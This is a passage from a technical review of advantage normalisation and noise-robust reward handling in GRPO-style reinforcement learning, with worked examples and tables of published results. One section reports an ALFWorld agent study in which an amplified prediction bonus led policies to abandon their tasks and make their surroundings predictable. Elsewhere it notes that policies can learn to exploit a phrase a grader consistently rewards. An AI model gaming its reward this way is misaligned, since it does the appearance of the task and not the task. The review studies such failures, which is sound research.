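Between iterations 100 and 300, success rates spread out and the group divisor moved ahead. On the harder problems, it reached about 85% training accuracy, compared with 80% for the batch divisor and 78% for no divisor. The gap stopped widening after iteration 300. By then, the gradients of different prompts had become more aligned, which violates the assumption behind the proof. For the easy problems, a simpler explanation is that accuracy was also close to its ceiling.

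### Noise in the divisor

A group of eight answers gives only a rough estimate of the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards. If the policy solves a prompt 25% of the time, the true standard deviation is 0.43, but the standard deviation computed from the group is 0.33 if one answer is correct and 0.48 if three are. A correct answer gets an advantage of +2.65 in the first case and +1.29 in the second, although neither the policy nor the answer has changed. About half of this difference comes from the divisor and the rest from the group mean.

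Xu and Ding count noise in the group's standard deviation as one of three sources of extra variance in GRPO, together with the noisy group mean and the zero-variance groups. They estimate that with groups of eight and a success rate of 10% or 90%, GRPO's gradient has about 1.97 times the variance of SPO's. Zero-variance groups account for a factor of 1.76 and the noisy mean for nearly all the rest, so little of that increase reflects the divisor. They give no number for the noise in the standard deviation.

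When rewards are right-or-wrong, the group size limits how much dividing by the standard deviation can distort the relative weight of groups. In a mixed group of eight, the standard deviation is always between 0.33 and 0.50, so dividing by it can change the relative weight of two mixed groups by at most a factor of 1.5. The limit is about 2 for groups of 16 and 4 for groups of 64. Continuous rewards have no such limit, because their standard deviation can be arbitrarily close to zero.

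### Head-to-head results

The cleanest comparison is by Ge and colleagues, who changed only the divisor and ran each version three times. The final accuracies, in percent, were:

| Model and test | Group divisor | Batch divisor | No divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, easy GSM8K problems | 97.2 | 96.1 | 95.1 |
| 1.5B, hard GSM8K problems | 87.1 | 85.3 | 84.2 |
| 1.5B, MATH Level 2 | 58.3 | 55.7 | 54.1 |
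| 7B, its own training problems | 85.9 | 85.4 | 86.1 |

The small model did best with the group divisor on all three tests. With three runs each, the gaps on the hard GSM8K problems could be due to chance, but the gaps on MATH Level 2 are too large for that. The learning rate was the best one for training without a divisor, so poor tuning does not explain that version's lower scores.

The optimiser may explain part of the result. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so multiplying all the advantages by a constant has almost no effect. But in these runs the average covered about 1,000 gradient steps, roughly the whole of training. As rewards became less varied, gradients from undivided advantages would have shrunk faster than the average could adjust, leaving smaller steps late in training. The batch divisor corrects some of this shrinkage, and its results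 fell between those of the other two options on every test of the small model. The experiment does not separate this effect from that of the balance between prompts.

At 7 billion parameters, the three rules gave indistinguishable results. The model solved 68% of the training problems at the start, so few prompts produced an update, and these had similar success rates. IS-GRPO reached 87.1%, one point above training without a divisor, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points between runs. In a single run on harder problems, the group divisor finished about 2 points ahead of the batch divisor and 6 points ahead of training without a divisor on the AMC competition, a small test on which individual scores fluctuate.

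Xu and Ding report the opposite ranking for an 8-billion-parameter model that could run Python code. Each batch had 2,048 rollouts, with eight for each of 256 prompts in GRPO and one for each of 2,048 prompts in SPO. On five mathematics competitions, the most common of 32 answers was correct 63.8% of the time for SPO and 60.4% for GRPO. Single answers were almost equally accurate on average, at 56.0% for SPO and 55.7% for GRPO. SPO also changes the baseline and the choice of prompts, so these results cannot show which divisor is better. Performance dropped sharply when they removed the running baseline but kept the batch divisor, which suggests that the baseline contributes more than the divisor.

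In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), AI agents designed and tested 63 variants of GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. Standard GRPO scored 47.8 on a weighted average of six benchmarks. BN-GRPO, which uses a batch divisor, scored 44.2, and SA-GRPO, which divides by a fixed number, scored 34.5.

Both variants changed more than the divisor. BN-GRPO limited advantages to between −3 and +3 and moved the KL penalty and entropy bonus into the loss. More than half of its deficit came from one 30-problem competition, on which it solved 12 problems instead of 15. SA-GRPO mixed the batch mean into its baseline, so prompt difficulty no longer cancelled out. Its single-answer accuracy on MATH-500 was slightly higher than GRPO's, at 73.2% against 72.4%. It did badly on tests that count a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeds, where its score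 on the 2024 AIME fell from 50% to 20%. The policy's answers had probably become less varied, and the baseline is at least as likely a cause as the divisor.

AV-GRPO, another variant in the same search, divides by an "analytic" standard deviation, the square root of the mean squared reward minus the squared mean. This is algebraically the same as GRPO's divisor, apart from a minimum value, yet AV-GRPO scored 50.9, 3.1 points above GRPO. The gain must come from its stricter format penalty, its weaker entropy bonus, the minimum value or chance. BN-GRPO's 3.6-point loss is about the same size as this gain, so it is weak evidence against the batch divisor.

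### Why the pool of samples matters for agents

An agent's episode has many steps, and training software may treat each one as a separate sample. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) studied agents doing household tasks in the text-based environment ALFWorld, in groups of four episodes with up to 50 steps each. The software calculated the mean and standard deviation over all the steps in a group, up to 200 samples, rather than over the four episodes.

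A larger pool allows much larger advantages. With n samples, no advantage can exceed (n − 1)/√n if the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by n − 1. This limit is 1.5 for four episodes and about 14 for 200 steps. Wang measured advantages between 5 and 9 in size. An episode of 50 steps also counts five times as much towards the pool's mean as one of 10 steps.

Wang added a small bonus for predicting the next observation. Success earned 10 points, while the bonuses over a whole episode could add up to at most 0.1. But in groups where every episode failed, dividing by the standard deviation magnified the bonuses, just as it magnifies the length bonuses in *EFRame*'s example. Multiplying every bonus in such a group by a constant multiplies the standard deviation by the same constant, so the constant cancels out. Success ended at 0 or 1% whether the bonus was kept at its original size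 or reduced to a third or a tenth of it.

The policy learned to make its surroundings predictable and stopped completing tasks. All eleven runs that combined this reward with ordinary group division and no filtering collapsed this way. When Wang removed only the division, success returned to the level of training without the bonus. Skipping the groups in which every episode failed helped less, leaving success 9.9 points short. A zero-variance filter would have missed these groups.

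A simplified example with whole episodes shows how the three divisors treat such a bonus. Suppose all four episodes in one group fail and their bonuses have a standard deviation of 0.03, while in another group two of four episodes succeed and earn 10 points.

| Divisor | Failed episode with a bonus 0.03 above average | Successful episode |
|---|---|---|
| Group standard deviation | +1.00 | +1.00 |
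| None | +0.03 | +5.00 |
| Batch standard deviation | +0.008 | +1.41 |

With the group divisor, a slightly better prediction counts as much as completing the task. The batch divisor keeps the prediction bonus small as long as some group in the batch contains both successes and failures. If every episode in the batch fails, the batch divisor enlarges the bonus just as the group divisor does.

### Which divisor suits which run

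The group divisor has the best direct evidence when answers are graded as right or wrong, the grader is accurate and the prompts vary in difficulty. It also suits projects that mainly aim to improve on hard prompts. In the only controlled comparison, it beat the alternatives by a few points on a small model but did no better than them on a larger model that had already solved most of its training problems.

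With reward-model scores, the group divisor also helps by limiting the effect of one extreme score. In the earlier example, where a bad answer received 42 instead of 2, its advantage was +2.63 with the group divisor but would be +32 with no divisor. In a batch of 64 groups where the other 63 are normal, the batch divisor gives it +13.3 and shrinks every advantage in the normal groups by 22%.

Leaving out the divisor is safer when the reward combines a main term with small secondary ones, or when rewards within many groups differ only because of grading noise. Without the divisor, small differences in reward produce only small advantages. The resulting objective, the average reward, is also the easiest to interpret. However, the update size depends on the reward's units and shrinks as rewards become more uniform, so the learning rate needs more careful tuning.

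Dividing by the batch's standard deviation keeps the same balance between prompts as using no divisor, but removes the dependence on the reward's units. Unlike the group's standard deviation, it also works with a single rollout per prompt. However, it makes each group's advantages depend on the rest of the batch. With Adam and a steady mix of prompts, it should behave much like no divisor, so for right-or-wrong rewards the practical decision is mostly whether to divide by the group's standard deviation. With groups of eight, that decision changes the relative weight of groups containing both right and wrong answers by a factor of 1.5 at most. An engineer with a limited budget for experiments may gain more from improving the grader or the choice of prompts.

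## Correcting advantages for grading errors and extreme scores

Changing the divisor changes how much each group counts, but a wrong grade still pushes the policy in the wrong direction. Several methods adjust the advantages themselves. They can make the update correct on average or limit the damage from a wrong grade, but they can't identify which grades are wrong.

### Rescaling rewards with known error rates

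El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, borrow a repair from research on classifiers trained with wrong labels. Subtracting the grader's false-positive rate (FPR) from every reward brings the average for wrong answers to 0. The average for correct ones becomes J, which is 1 minus the FPR and the false-negative rate (FNR). Dividing by J then brings correct answers to 1:

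corrected reward = (r − FPR) / J

With a false-positive rate of 20% and a false-negative rate of 10%, J is 0.7. A pass becomes 1.143 and a rejection becomes −0.286. A correct answer passes 90% of the time, so it averages 0.9 × 1.143 − 0.1 × 0.286 = 1. A wrong answer passes 20% of the time, so it averages 0.2 × 1.143 − 0.8 × 0.286 = 0.

The averages are now right, but individual rewards vary more. If s is the policy's success rate on the prompt, the variance of the corrected rewards is

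s(1 − s) + [ s·FNR(1 − FNR) + (1 − s)·FPR(1 − FPR) ] / J²

The first term comes from real differences between answers and the second from grading errors. At s = 50%, the terms are 0.25 and 0.26 for the grader above, so the variance is about twice that of a perfect grader's rewards. With error rates of 40% and 50%, J is only 0.1 and the variance is 99 times that of a perfect grader's rewards.

Subtracting the group mean cancels the FPR in the numerator, leaving a corrected advantage of (r_i − mean)/J. If the error rates are the same for every prompt, the correction multiplies every advantage in the run by the same constant, 1/J. It enlarges the signal and the noise equally and does not change the direction of the reward gradient. A higher learning rate would have the same effect under plain gradient ascent, and Adam would cancel most of the change.

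The constant matters when training includes a KL penalty. As Rad and colleagues found, grading errors weaken the reward relative to the penalty, and the correction restores the intended balance. Multiplying the KL coefficient by J would also restore it.

The correction can be more useful when error rates differ between prompts. Suppose J is 0.9 for whole-number answers and 0.45 for square roots. Without a correction, square-root problems have half the influence they should have relative to whole-number problems. Dividing by each prompt's J restores equal influence, but it multiplies the noise by 2.2 in square-root groups and by 1.1 in whole-number groups. El Mansouri and colleagues used a single pair of error rates for all prompts and left prompt-specific rates to future work.

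### Why dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the correction

Dividing all the rewards in a group by J also divides their standard deviation by J. Standard GRPO divides by this standard deviation, so J cancels and the correction has no effect on the advantages. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore replace the observed standard deviation with an estimate of the one a perfect grader would have produced. They calculate the variance of the corrected rewards, subtract the part due to grading errors, and take the square root.

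With only eight answers, this estimate is rough and can even be negative. Suppose the grader passes 15% of incorrect answers and fails 15% of correct ones, and it passes one answer out of eight. The corrected rewards have a variance of 0.255, but the part due to grading errors is 0.260, so subtracting it gives a negative estimate. El Mansouri and colleagues replace negative estimates with a small positive minimum. If that minimum were 0.01, the passed answer would get an advantage of 12.5, compared with 2.65 in standard GRPO. The group's update would be among the largest in the batch even though there is no evidence that any of its answers is correct.

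### Tests of the correction

El Mansouri and colleagues injected random errors at known rates while training two small models on GSM8K. Their corrected version of Dr. GRPO beat the uncorrected one in all ten comparisons. Accuracy, in percent, changed as follows:

| False-positive / false-negative rate | J | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 15% | 0.8 | 71.1 → 71.8 | 60.1 → 70.6 |
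| 10% / 20% | 0.7 | 69.4 → 71.2 | 59.8 → 71.0 |
| 20% / 30% | 0.5 | 65.9 → 70.6 | 53.0 → 68.5 |
| 30% / 40% | 0.3 | 62.2 → 68.3 | 50.2 → 54.7 |
| 40% / 50% | 0.1 | 48.4 → 56.3 | 35.0 → 38.5 |

With a perfect grader, the models reached 74.3% and 65.7%. In three of its five corrected runs, the Llama model scored 2.8 to 5.4 points higher with a noisy grader than with a perfect one. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation. A simpler explanation is that the correction strengthens the reward relative to the KL penalty, which might have helped the noise-free run as well. An uncorrected run with a smaller KL coefficient would settle the question, but the main results do not include one.

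The method also helped when the error rates had to be estimated. El Mansouri and colleagues measured the rates for two reward models on 1,494 GSM8K examples, half of them with deliberately corrupted answers. The method then raised accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 points. The gains were 0.1 and 1.5 points on programming problems, with a reward model that passed 53% of wrong programs.

The evidence for the GRPO version is weaker. It gained 2.2 to 2.8 points in three comparisons. El Mansouri and colleagues also tested a variant that corrects the rewards but keeps the ordinary standard deviation, which should give the same advantages as no correction. The variant's scores still differed from those of uncorrected GRPO by −0.3, −3.7 and +0.8 points. El Mansouri and colleagues take the 3.7-point drop as a sign that the method needs both parts. Since the variant is equivalent to uncorrected GRPO, the drop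 more likely reflects chance variation between runs, and it is larger than any of the GRPO version's gains.

Zhu and Kang tested another correction method, PGFC, on data with 50% noise. Even with the true noise rates, it did not consistently improve on plain GRPO. The correction above assumes that grading errors are independent, but in their data the wrong reference answers never changed. If a prompt's reference answer is wrong, the grader rejects every correct response, and multiplying the advantages by a positive constant cannot correct their signs.

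### Discounting lopsided groups

Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting*, aim for the smallest average error instead of the right average. They are concerned with correct answers that rest on flawed reasoning, and with sound reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. Their method, S-GRPO, assumes that each reward is the reverse of what it should be with probability p, in either direction. If q is the observed share of passes in a group and t the true share, then q = (1 − p)t + p(1 − t), which gives

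t = (q − p) / (1 − 2p)

S-GRPO limits t to between 0 and 1, then multiplies all of the group's advantages by a weight w. The best weight minimises the average squared difference between the weighted advantages and the ones an error-free grader would give. Both sets of advantages have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1, so this difference is w² − 2wρ + 1, where ρ is the correlation between observed and true rewards. The minimum is at w = ρ, which works out as

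w = (1 − 2p) · √( t(1 − t) / (q(1 − q)) )

For groups of eight, the weights are:

| Assumed flip rate p | Weight with 1 of 8 correct | Weight with 4 of 8 correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 15% | 0 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.60 |

The weight for one pass out of eight reaches zero at p = 12.5%, because flips alone would then produce one pass in eight on average. By symmetry, S-GRPO also discards groups with seven passes.

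S-GRPO and the corrected version of GRPO start from similar assumptions but pull in opposite directions. If the grader reverses 10% of verdicts, a passed answer gets these advantages:

| Method | 1 of 8 passed | 4 of 8 passed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | +2.65 | +1.00 |
| Noise-corrected GRPO | +4.68 | +1.13 |
| Noise-corrected Dr. GRPO | +1.09 | +0.63 |
| S-GRPO | +1.11 | +0.80 |

Noise-corrected GRPO enlarges advantages to offset the signal that grading errors remove on average, while S-GRPO shrinks them because any particular advantage may be wrong. S-GRPO is the safer choice for groups with few passes, where a single false positive does the most harm.

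### What a wrong flip rate does

If p is set too high, S-GRPO discards rare successes. Suppose the policy solves a prompt 5% of the time and the grader makes no mistakes. Of the groups that contain both right and wrong answers, 83% have exactly one correct answer. With p set to 15%, S-GRPO discards all of these groups, so the policy learns very little from its first successes on hard problems.

If p is too low, S-GRPO keeps many groups whose only passes are false positives, and it keeps some even when p is correct. If the grader reverses 20% of verdicts on a prompt that the policy can't solve, half of the groups of eight contain two to six false positives. S-GRPO with p = 20% still gives these groups positive weights, because it treats two or more passes as evidence of some real success.

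A single flip rate also poorly describes a grader whose two error rates differ. In the earlier worked example, the grader at step 600 passed 25.5% of wrong answers and rejected 7.4% of correct ones, which average to a p of about 16%. With that p, S-GRPO would discard groups with seven passes, although the grader rejects fairly few correct answers. It would also give groups with two passes a weight of 0.53, even though false positives alone would produce about two passes if every answer were wrong.

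### Tests of S-GRPO

Shen and colleagues reversed 10% and then 20% of the rewards at random and trained for 100 steps. At 10%, standard GRPO learned more slowly than S-GRPO. At 20%, GRPO made no meaningful progress, while S-GRPO continued to improve. The test shows that S-GRPO has an early advantage, but it doesn't show that GRPO cannot learn at this noise level. Reversing 20% of the rewards leaves J at 0.6, and the policies that Rad and colleagues trained for 1,410 steps still improved at J = 0.3.

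Without added noise, S-GRPO averaged 49.7% on four mathematics benchmarks with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 46.3% for GRPO and 47.3% for Dr. GRPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it reached 56.0%, compared with 51.5% for GRPO. Each figure is the average of the three best checkpoints in a run, so the reported standard deviations do not measure variation between runs.

The best value of p was 15% for the smaller model and 10% for the larger one. Shen and colleagues infer from this that larger models produce fewer mismatches between reasoning and answer. But they chose p by its effect on accuracy and did not measure how often mismatches occurred. The gains may therefore come from tuning how much weight lopsided groups receive, regardless of the true error rate.

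### Bounding extreme scores

Error rates for right-or-wrong verdicts do not describe a reward model that occasionally gives an absurd score. In the earlier example, a reward model gave 42 to an answer that deserved 2, which left almost no difference between the advantages of the other seven answers. Li and colleagues deal with such scores in two steps. They first replace the group mean with a reference value θ that resists outliers. They then limit how far any score can lie from it, using

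b(u) = u / √(1 + (u/κ)²), where u = r − θ

Small distances stay almost unchanged, and no distance can exceed κ. Dividing the limited distances by their root mean square gives the advantages. In the simplest version, θ is the value at which the limited distances add up to zero. For larger groups, Li and colleagues can also split the scores into blocks, find a reference for each block and combine the references.

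Even with a robust reference, an extreme score can distort the advantages. If the divisor is the ordinary root-mean-square distance, the extreme score inflates it and shrinks the other advantages towards zero. If the divisor is also robust to outliers, the extreme score's own advantage can grow without limit. Bounding the distances from the reference avoids both problems.

With κ = 4, about twice the normal spread of the scores in the example, the results after the error are:

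| Deserved score | Standard advantage | Bounded advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (scored 42) | +2.63 | +2.01 |
| 3 | −0.57 | −1.24 |
| 4 | −0.49 | −0.94 |
| 5 (two answers) | −0.41 | −0.54 |
| 6 | −0.33 | −0.05 |
| 7 | −0.25 | +0.44 |
| 8 | −0.16 | +0.87 |

The answers that deserve 3 and 8 are now 2.11 apart instead of 0.41, and a faulty score of 402 would hardly change that. But the worst answer still gets the largest advantage, because bounding preserves the information in the other seven scores without correcting the bad one. Bounding also can't help with right-or-wrong rewards, because a false positive gets the same score as a correct answer.

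Li and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 saved groups of 16 scores from a reward model. They shifted one score in each group and measured how much the divisor grew and how much of the difference between the other answers' advantages survived. The size of the shift is in standard deviations of all the scores:

| Shift | Growth of divisor: standard / bounded | Differences retained: standard / bounded |
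|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.92× / 1.88× | 14.5% / 52.9% |
| 16 | 27.40× / 1.91× | 3.6% / 52.0% |

This test is severe because most of the variation in the scores lay between prompts, so a shift of four overall standard deviations was about 28 times the typical spread within a group. The bounded divisor still nearly doubled because κ was 1, about six times that spread. One distance of 1 alongside 15 distances of about 0.165 raises the root mean square to 0.30. A smaller κ would protect the other answers better but would also compress more of the real differences.

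The test shows that the calculation works as intended, but not that it improves a policy. In training with the same reward model, the bounded advantages raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.0 point across three runs. Two thirds of that gain came from AIME 2025, where it amounts to one extra problem out of 30. Li and colleagues report a gain of 4.0 points for their full method, which also changes how the algorithm combines token probabilities.

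### When the extreme score is right

An unusually high score may be the most valuable result in the group. If the answer that scored 42 really is that good, bounding cuts its advantage by about a quarter, from +2.63 to +2.01. Bounding also reinforces the answers that scored 7 and 8, which standard GRPO would make less likely, so the policy learns more from minor differences in score.

The farther a score is from the reference, the more κ distorts it. For a score at distance |u|, the error is at most |u|³/(2κ²). With κ = 4, a distance of 1 shrinks by 3%, a distance of 3 by 20%, and a distance of 8 by 55%, to 3.6.

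*Verify, Act, Distill* (2026), a paper on robot control, compares ways of turning scores into advantages, including one that uses only their rank order. Ranking ignores how far apart the scores are, so it limits extreme scores more than bounding does. On one set of long tasks, ranking reached 48.6, compared with 52.6 for ordinary standardised scores and 53.4 for a scheme that uses only the top candidate. On another set, ranking scored 0.9 points higher than standardisation. With 500 trials per method on the first set, a four-point difference could be due to chance, so this is only weak evidence against reducing the weight of the best result.

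### Softmax weights and small errors

Hernandez, Koo and colleagues (2026), in *SoftmaxGRPO*, replace standardisation with weights that grow exponentially with reward:

w_i = exp(r_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(r_j/τ),  A_i = G·w_i − 1

The temperature τ sets how strongly the weights favour the best answers. If no reward is wrong by more than δ, each weight changes by at most a factor of e^(2δ/τ) in either direction. With τ = 0.1, errors of up to 0.01 change a weight by at most 22%, so the method is useful against small disturbances. For example, when all eight answers are wrong and their length bonuses differ by no more than 0.01, every advantage stays below 0.1, whereas standard GRPO can give one answer an advantage of +2.65.

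For a wrong verdict, δ is 1 and the factor is e^20, or about 485 million, so the bound gives no protection. At τ = 0.1, SoftmaxGRPO gives a lone false positive in a group of eight an advantage of +7.0, compared with +2.65 in standard GRPO. But on prompts that the policy has mastered, a lone rejected answer gets −1.0 instead of −2.65. SoftmaxGRPO therefore suits a grader that rejects some correct answers but almost never passes wrong ones.

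A higher temperature tightens the bound but lowers accuracy. In tests by Hernandez and colleagues on GSM8K with groups of eight, accuracy fell from 75.8% at τ = 0.1 to 61.1% at τ = 1. SoftmaxGRPO scored 0.4 to 2.3 points higher than GRPO on three tasks with exact graders, and 1.2 to 7.0 points higher when the reward was only the similarity to a reference answer. None of these tests included grading errors injected at a known rate.

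### Smoothing with each prompt's history

Zhu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PSPO*, reduce the sampling noise in a group's mean and standard deviation by combining them with results from earlier visits to the same prompt. If μ_t is the group mean on visit t, the smoothed mean is

m_t = (1 − α)·m_(t−1) + α·μ_t

where α is the weight of the current group. A similar formula smooths the variance, with an extra term for changes in the mean.

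If the policy's success rate stays at 50%, the mean of eight rewards has a standard error of 0.18. Smoothing with α = 0.5 eventually reduces this to 0.10. Smoothing also lets a zero-variance group produce an update. If the smoothed mean was 0.5 and all eight new answers are right, the smoothed mean rises to 0.75, and each answer's reward is 0.25 above it.

The drawback is that the smoothed mean lags behind the current success rate. With 7,000 training prompts and 64 per batch, about 109 steps pass between visits to the same prompt. Suppose the success rate on a prompt rises from 25% to 50% to 75% over three visits. With α = 0.5, the smoothed mean reaches only 56% by the third. Answers then score 0.19 above the baseline on average, which raises the advantages of right and wrong answers alike. This mostly adds noise rather than bias, because the part of the baseline that comes from history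 does not depend on the current answers.

An outdated standard deviation can do more harm. The published formula computes its divisor only from earlier visits. Suppose α = 0.99 and half the answers are right on the first visit, none on the second and one on the third. The divisor on the third visit is then 0.07, and the correct answer gets an advantage of about +12.

Zhu and colleagues tried seven levels of smoothing. The best was α = 0.99, which gives history a weight of only 1% and reduces the noise in the mean by about 1%. The worst was averaging all visits equally, which has the longest lag. They conclude that recent rewards matter most because the policy keeps changing.

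In their main results, all with α = 0.99, smoothing alone raised the average score in five of nine comparisons and lowered it in four, with changes from −1.2 to +4.2 points. Dropping the small extra term from the variance formula changed scores for the same five models by −2.9 to +4.1 points. At α = 0.99 that term is negligible unless a group has almost no variance, so much of this change is probably chance. The experiments give little reason to expect a gain from smoothing.

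### What each method needs to know

| Method | Needed in advance | Effect of a wrong value |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-corrected Dr. GRPO | The sum of the two error rates | Reward too strong or too weak relative to the KL penalty |
| Noise-corrected GRPO | Both error rates | Wrong balance between groups, with very large advantages in some |
| S-GRPO | One flip rate for both kinds of error | Discards real successes if too high, keeps false positives if too low |
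| Bounded advantages | The normal spread of scores within a group | Compresses real differences if κ is too small, protects little if it is too large |
| SoftmaxGRPO | The scale of the rewards and of their errors | Lets one answer dominate if τ is too low, learns slowly if it is too high |
| PSPO smoothing | How quickly the policy changes | Outdated baselines and divisors if α is too low |

Error rates are the hardest of these to obtain, because measuring them requires trusted labels. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that when J is 0.7, about 1,800 labelled correct answers and 1,800 labelled wrong ones are enough to estimate J to within 10% with 95% confidence. When J is 0.3, the number needed for this guarantee rises to about 9,700 of each. The multiplier 1/J also needs updating as the error rates change. In the earlier worked example, it should have risen from 1.18 at step 100 to 1.49 at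 step 600.

Bounding is the easiest of these methods to justify when a reward model sometimes produces extreme scores. It needs no labels, since an engineer can read the normal spread of scores from the training log. For right-or-wrong rewards, S-GRPO with a small p is a cautious way to reduce the influence of lone false positives. None of these methods will stop the policy from learning to use a phrase that the grader consistently rewards.

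## Scaling the whole update by the reliability of the batch

Sometimes a whole batch is unreliable, because few of its groups carry information or because the grader failed for a while. An algorithm can then take a smaller step on that batch, but it has to apply the reduction where the comparison within groups does not cancel it.

### Why a penalty shared by the whole batch has no effect

Suppose an engineer measures the variance of all rewards in a batch, multiplies it by a coefficient and subtracts the result, c, from every reward. Each group's mean then falls by c as well, so

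(r_i − c) − (mean − c) = r_i − mean

The standard deviation does not change either, because shifting all the rewards by the same amount does not affect their spread. Every advantage is therefore unchanged with any of the three divisors. For example, with a batch variance of 0.25 and a coefficient of 0.5, the penalty is 0.125, so rewards of 1 and 0 become 0.875 and −0.125. In a group with one correct answer out of eight, the mean falls from 0.125 to 0, and the correct answer is still 0.875 above it. Any penalty that takes a single value per group, such as one based on the group's own variance, cancels in the same way.

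Dropping the baseline would not make the penalty effective, because subtracting the same constant from every reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged. A penalty can influence the policy only if it differs between rollouts of the same prompt.

If the algorithm divides by a standard deviation, multiplying every reward by a factor has no effect, because the division cancels the factor just as it cancels the correction 1/J. A batch-level rule therefore has to scale the advantages after normalisation, the gradient, or the learning rate. Scaling down the advantages leaves any KL penalty unchanged, so the penalty pulls the policy towards its reference model more strongly relative to the reward. Scaling down the gradient or the learning rate reduces the effects of the reward and the penalty together.

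### A learning rate set by the signal-to-noise ratio

Huang, Sheng and Zheng (2025), in *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derive such a rule from a guarantee on how much one step improves the policy. Let g be the true gradient of the training objective, and let V be the total variance of its estimate from one batch. If the curvature of the objective never exceeds L, a step with learning rate η raises the objective on average by at least

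η‖g‖² − (L/2) · η² · (‖g‖² + V)

The first term is the progress from moving along the true gradient, and the second is the most that curvature can take away. Noise enlarges only the second term. The expression is quadratic in η and reaches its maximum at

η = (1/L) · ‖g‖² / (‖g‖² + V)

Huang and colleagues then show that V is at most the variance of a single rollout's contribution divided by N, the number of prompts. They define the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) as ‖g‖² divided by the single-rollout variance, so both quantities are squared. Substituting gives

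η = η₀ · N·SNR / (1 + N·SNR)

where η₀ stands in for 1/L, which nobody knows in practice. Without noise, the rate is η₀. When N·SNR is 1, it is half of η₀.

A rate of c times the best one keeps a share 2c − c² of the guaranteed gain. That share is 91% at 70% of the best rate and zero at twice the best rate. At higher rates, the guarantee no longer rules out the policy getting worse. Steps that are somewhat too short therefore lose little of the guaranteed gain, which is the main argument for damping when in doubt.

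The derivation divides the variance by N rather than by the total number of rollouts, because rollouts for the same prompt may have correlated errors. If the errors are uncorrelated, the rule understates the batch's reliability by a factor of up to the group size. The proof also assumes a baseline that does not depend on the rollout being scored and no division by the group's standard deviation, so it does not cover GRPO.

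### Estimating the ratio and limiting the rate

Training software usually splits a batch into micro-batches that fit in memory and adds up their gradients. Huang and colleagues use the differences between these gradients to estimate the single-rollout variance. The squared length of the batch's average gradient contains the signal plus this variance divided by the number of rollouts, so they estimate the signal by subtracting the variance term and setting any negative result to zero. The procedure changed the time per training step by between −1.9% and +1.0%, which is within measurement error.

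They then clamp the learning rate to between 0.007 and 0.02. Their comparison runs use a fixed rate of 0.01. When the estimated signal is zero, the formula gives a learning rate of zero, but the clamp raises it to 0.007, which is 70% of the fixed rate.

This kind of estimate measures agreement between micro-batches, not whether the rewards are correct. If the grader rejects correct answers at random, the micro-batches disagree more and the rate falls. If the grader passes every answer that contains a certain phrase, the micro-batches consistently favor making that phrase more probable, and the rate can rise.

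### Results on Qwen3-4B-Base

The full method, OBLR-PO (Optimal Baseline and Learning-Rate Policy Optimization), also changes the baseline. The new baseline is an average of the rewards of the other rollouts in the group, each weighted by the squared norm of its ∇ log π term, because rollouts with large norms contribute most to the variance. This requires an extra backward pass and raised the time per step from about 39 to 67 seconds.

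Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems for at most 285 steps, with 32 prompts and 8 rollouts per batch. The final accuracies, in percent, were:

| Method | AMC23 | GSM8K | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, fixed rate | 52.5 | 85.6 | 70.2 | 23.1 |
| New baseline, fixed rate | 55.0 | 85.9 | 71.8 | 25.7 |
| New baseline, adaptive rate (OBLR-PO) | 57.5 | 87.2 | 72.2 | 24.6 |

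The last two rows differ only in the learning rate. The adaptive rate gained one problem out of 40 on AMC23, two out of 500 on MATH-500 and 1.3 points on GSM8K, but lost 1.2 points on OlympiadBench. The average gain is 0.75 points, and chance could account for it, since the paper doesn't report variation between runs. The adaptive rate also matched or improved the training curves of GRPO and two other algorithms, which is somewhat better evidence because the direction was consistent.

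### Whether the clamp does most of the work

For GRPO, the measured value of 1/SNR was about 14,300. With 32 prompts, N·SNR is 32/14,300, or 0.0022, and the fraction in the formula is also 0.0022. Huang and colleagues give no separate value for η₀, but the fraction shows what different values would do on a step with this SNR:

| η₀ | Rate before the clamp | Rate after the clamp |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00002 | 0.007 |
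| 0.02 | 0.00004 | 0.007 |
| 4.5 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 20 | 0.045 | 0.02 |

The first row cannot describe the experiments. The fraction is at most 1, so with η₀ = 0.01 the rate could never exceed 0.01, but the average adaptive rate was between 0.0102 and 0.0110. With η₀ = 0.02, the clamp would set the rate on every step unless the SNR rose to about 240 times the measured level. The formula would set the rate on typical steps only if η₀ were several hundred times the ordinary learning rate.

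Even then, the clamp would limit the highest rate to 2.9 times the lowest. The 14,300 is an average of 1/SNR over training, which gives the noisiest steps the most weight, so the SNR on a typical step may be higher than 1/14,300. The results could come from a useful SNR rule or from a learning rate that moves between 0.007 and 0.02 for other reasons. A run with random rates from the same range and with the same average would separate the two explanations.

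*Two Clocks* (Li, Quan and colleagues, 2026), a study of batch size in GRPO, also found ratios this low. It measured the gradient noise scale, which is roughly the batch size at which signal and noise are equally strong. The batches used for individual gradient steps were 60 to 2,000 times smaller than that. By the figures above, a batch of 256 rollouts is about 56 times smaller than the noise scale. When the batch is this small, the fraction is almost equal to N·SNR, so the formula makes the learning rate nearly proportional to the SNR.

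### Using variance to decide how far to trust a judge

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AWPO*, treat variance as a sign of information. They train models to call software tools, with two rewards. Fixed rules check the tool call and produce the outcome reward, and a model judge scores the reasoning from 0 to 1. Let σ_out be the standard deviation of the outcome rewards in a group, and σ_mix the standard deviation of the sum of both rewards. The method computes

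w = σ_mix / (σ_out + σ_mix)

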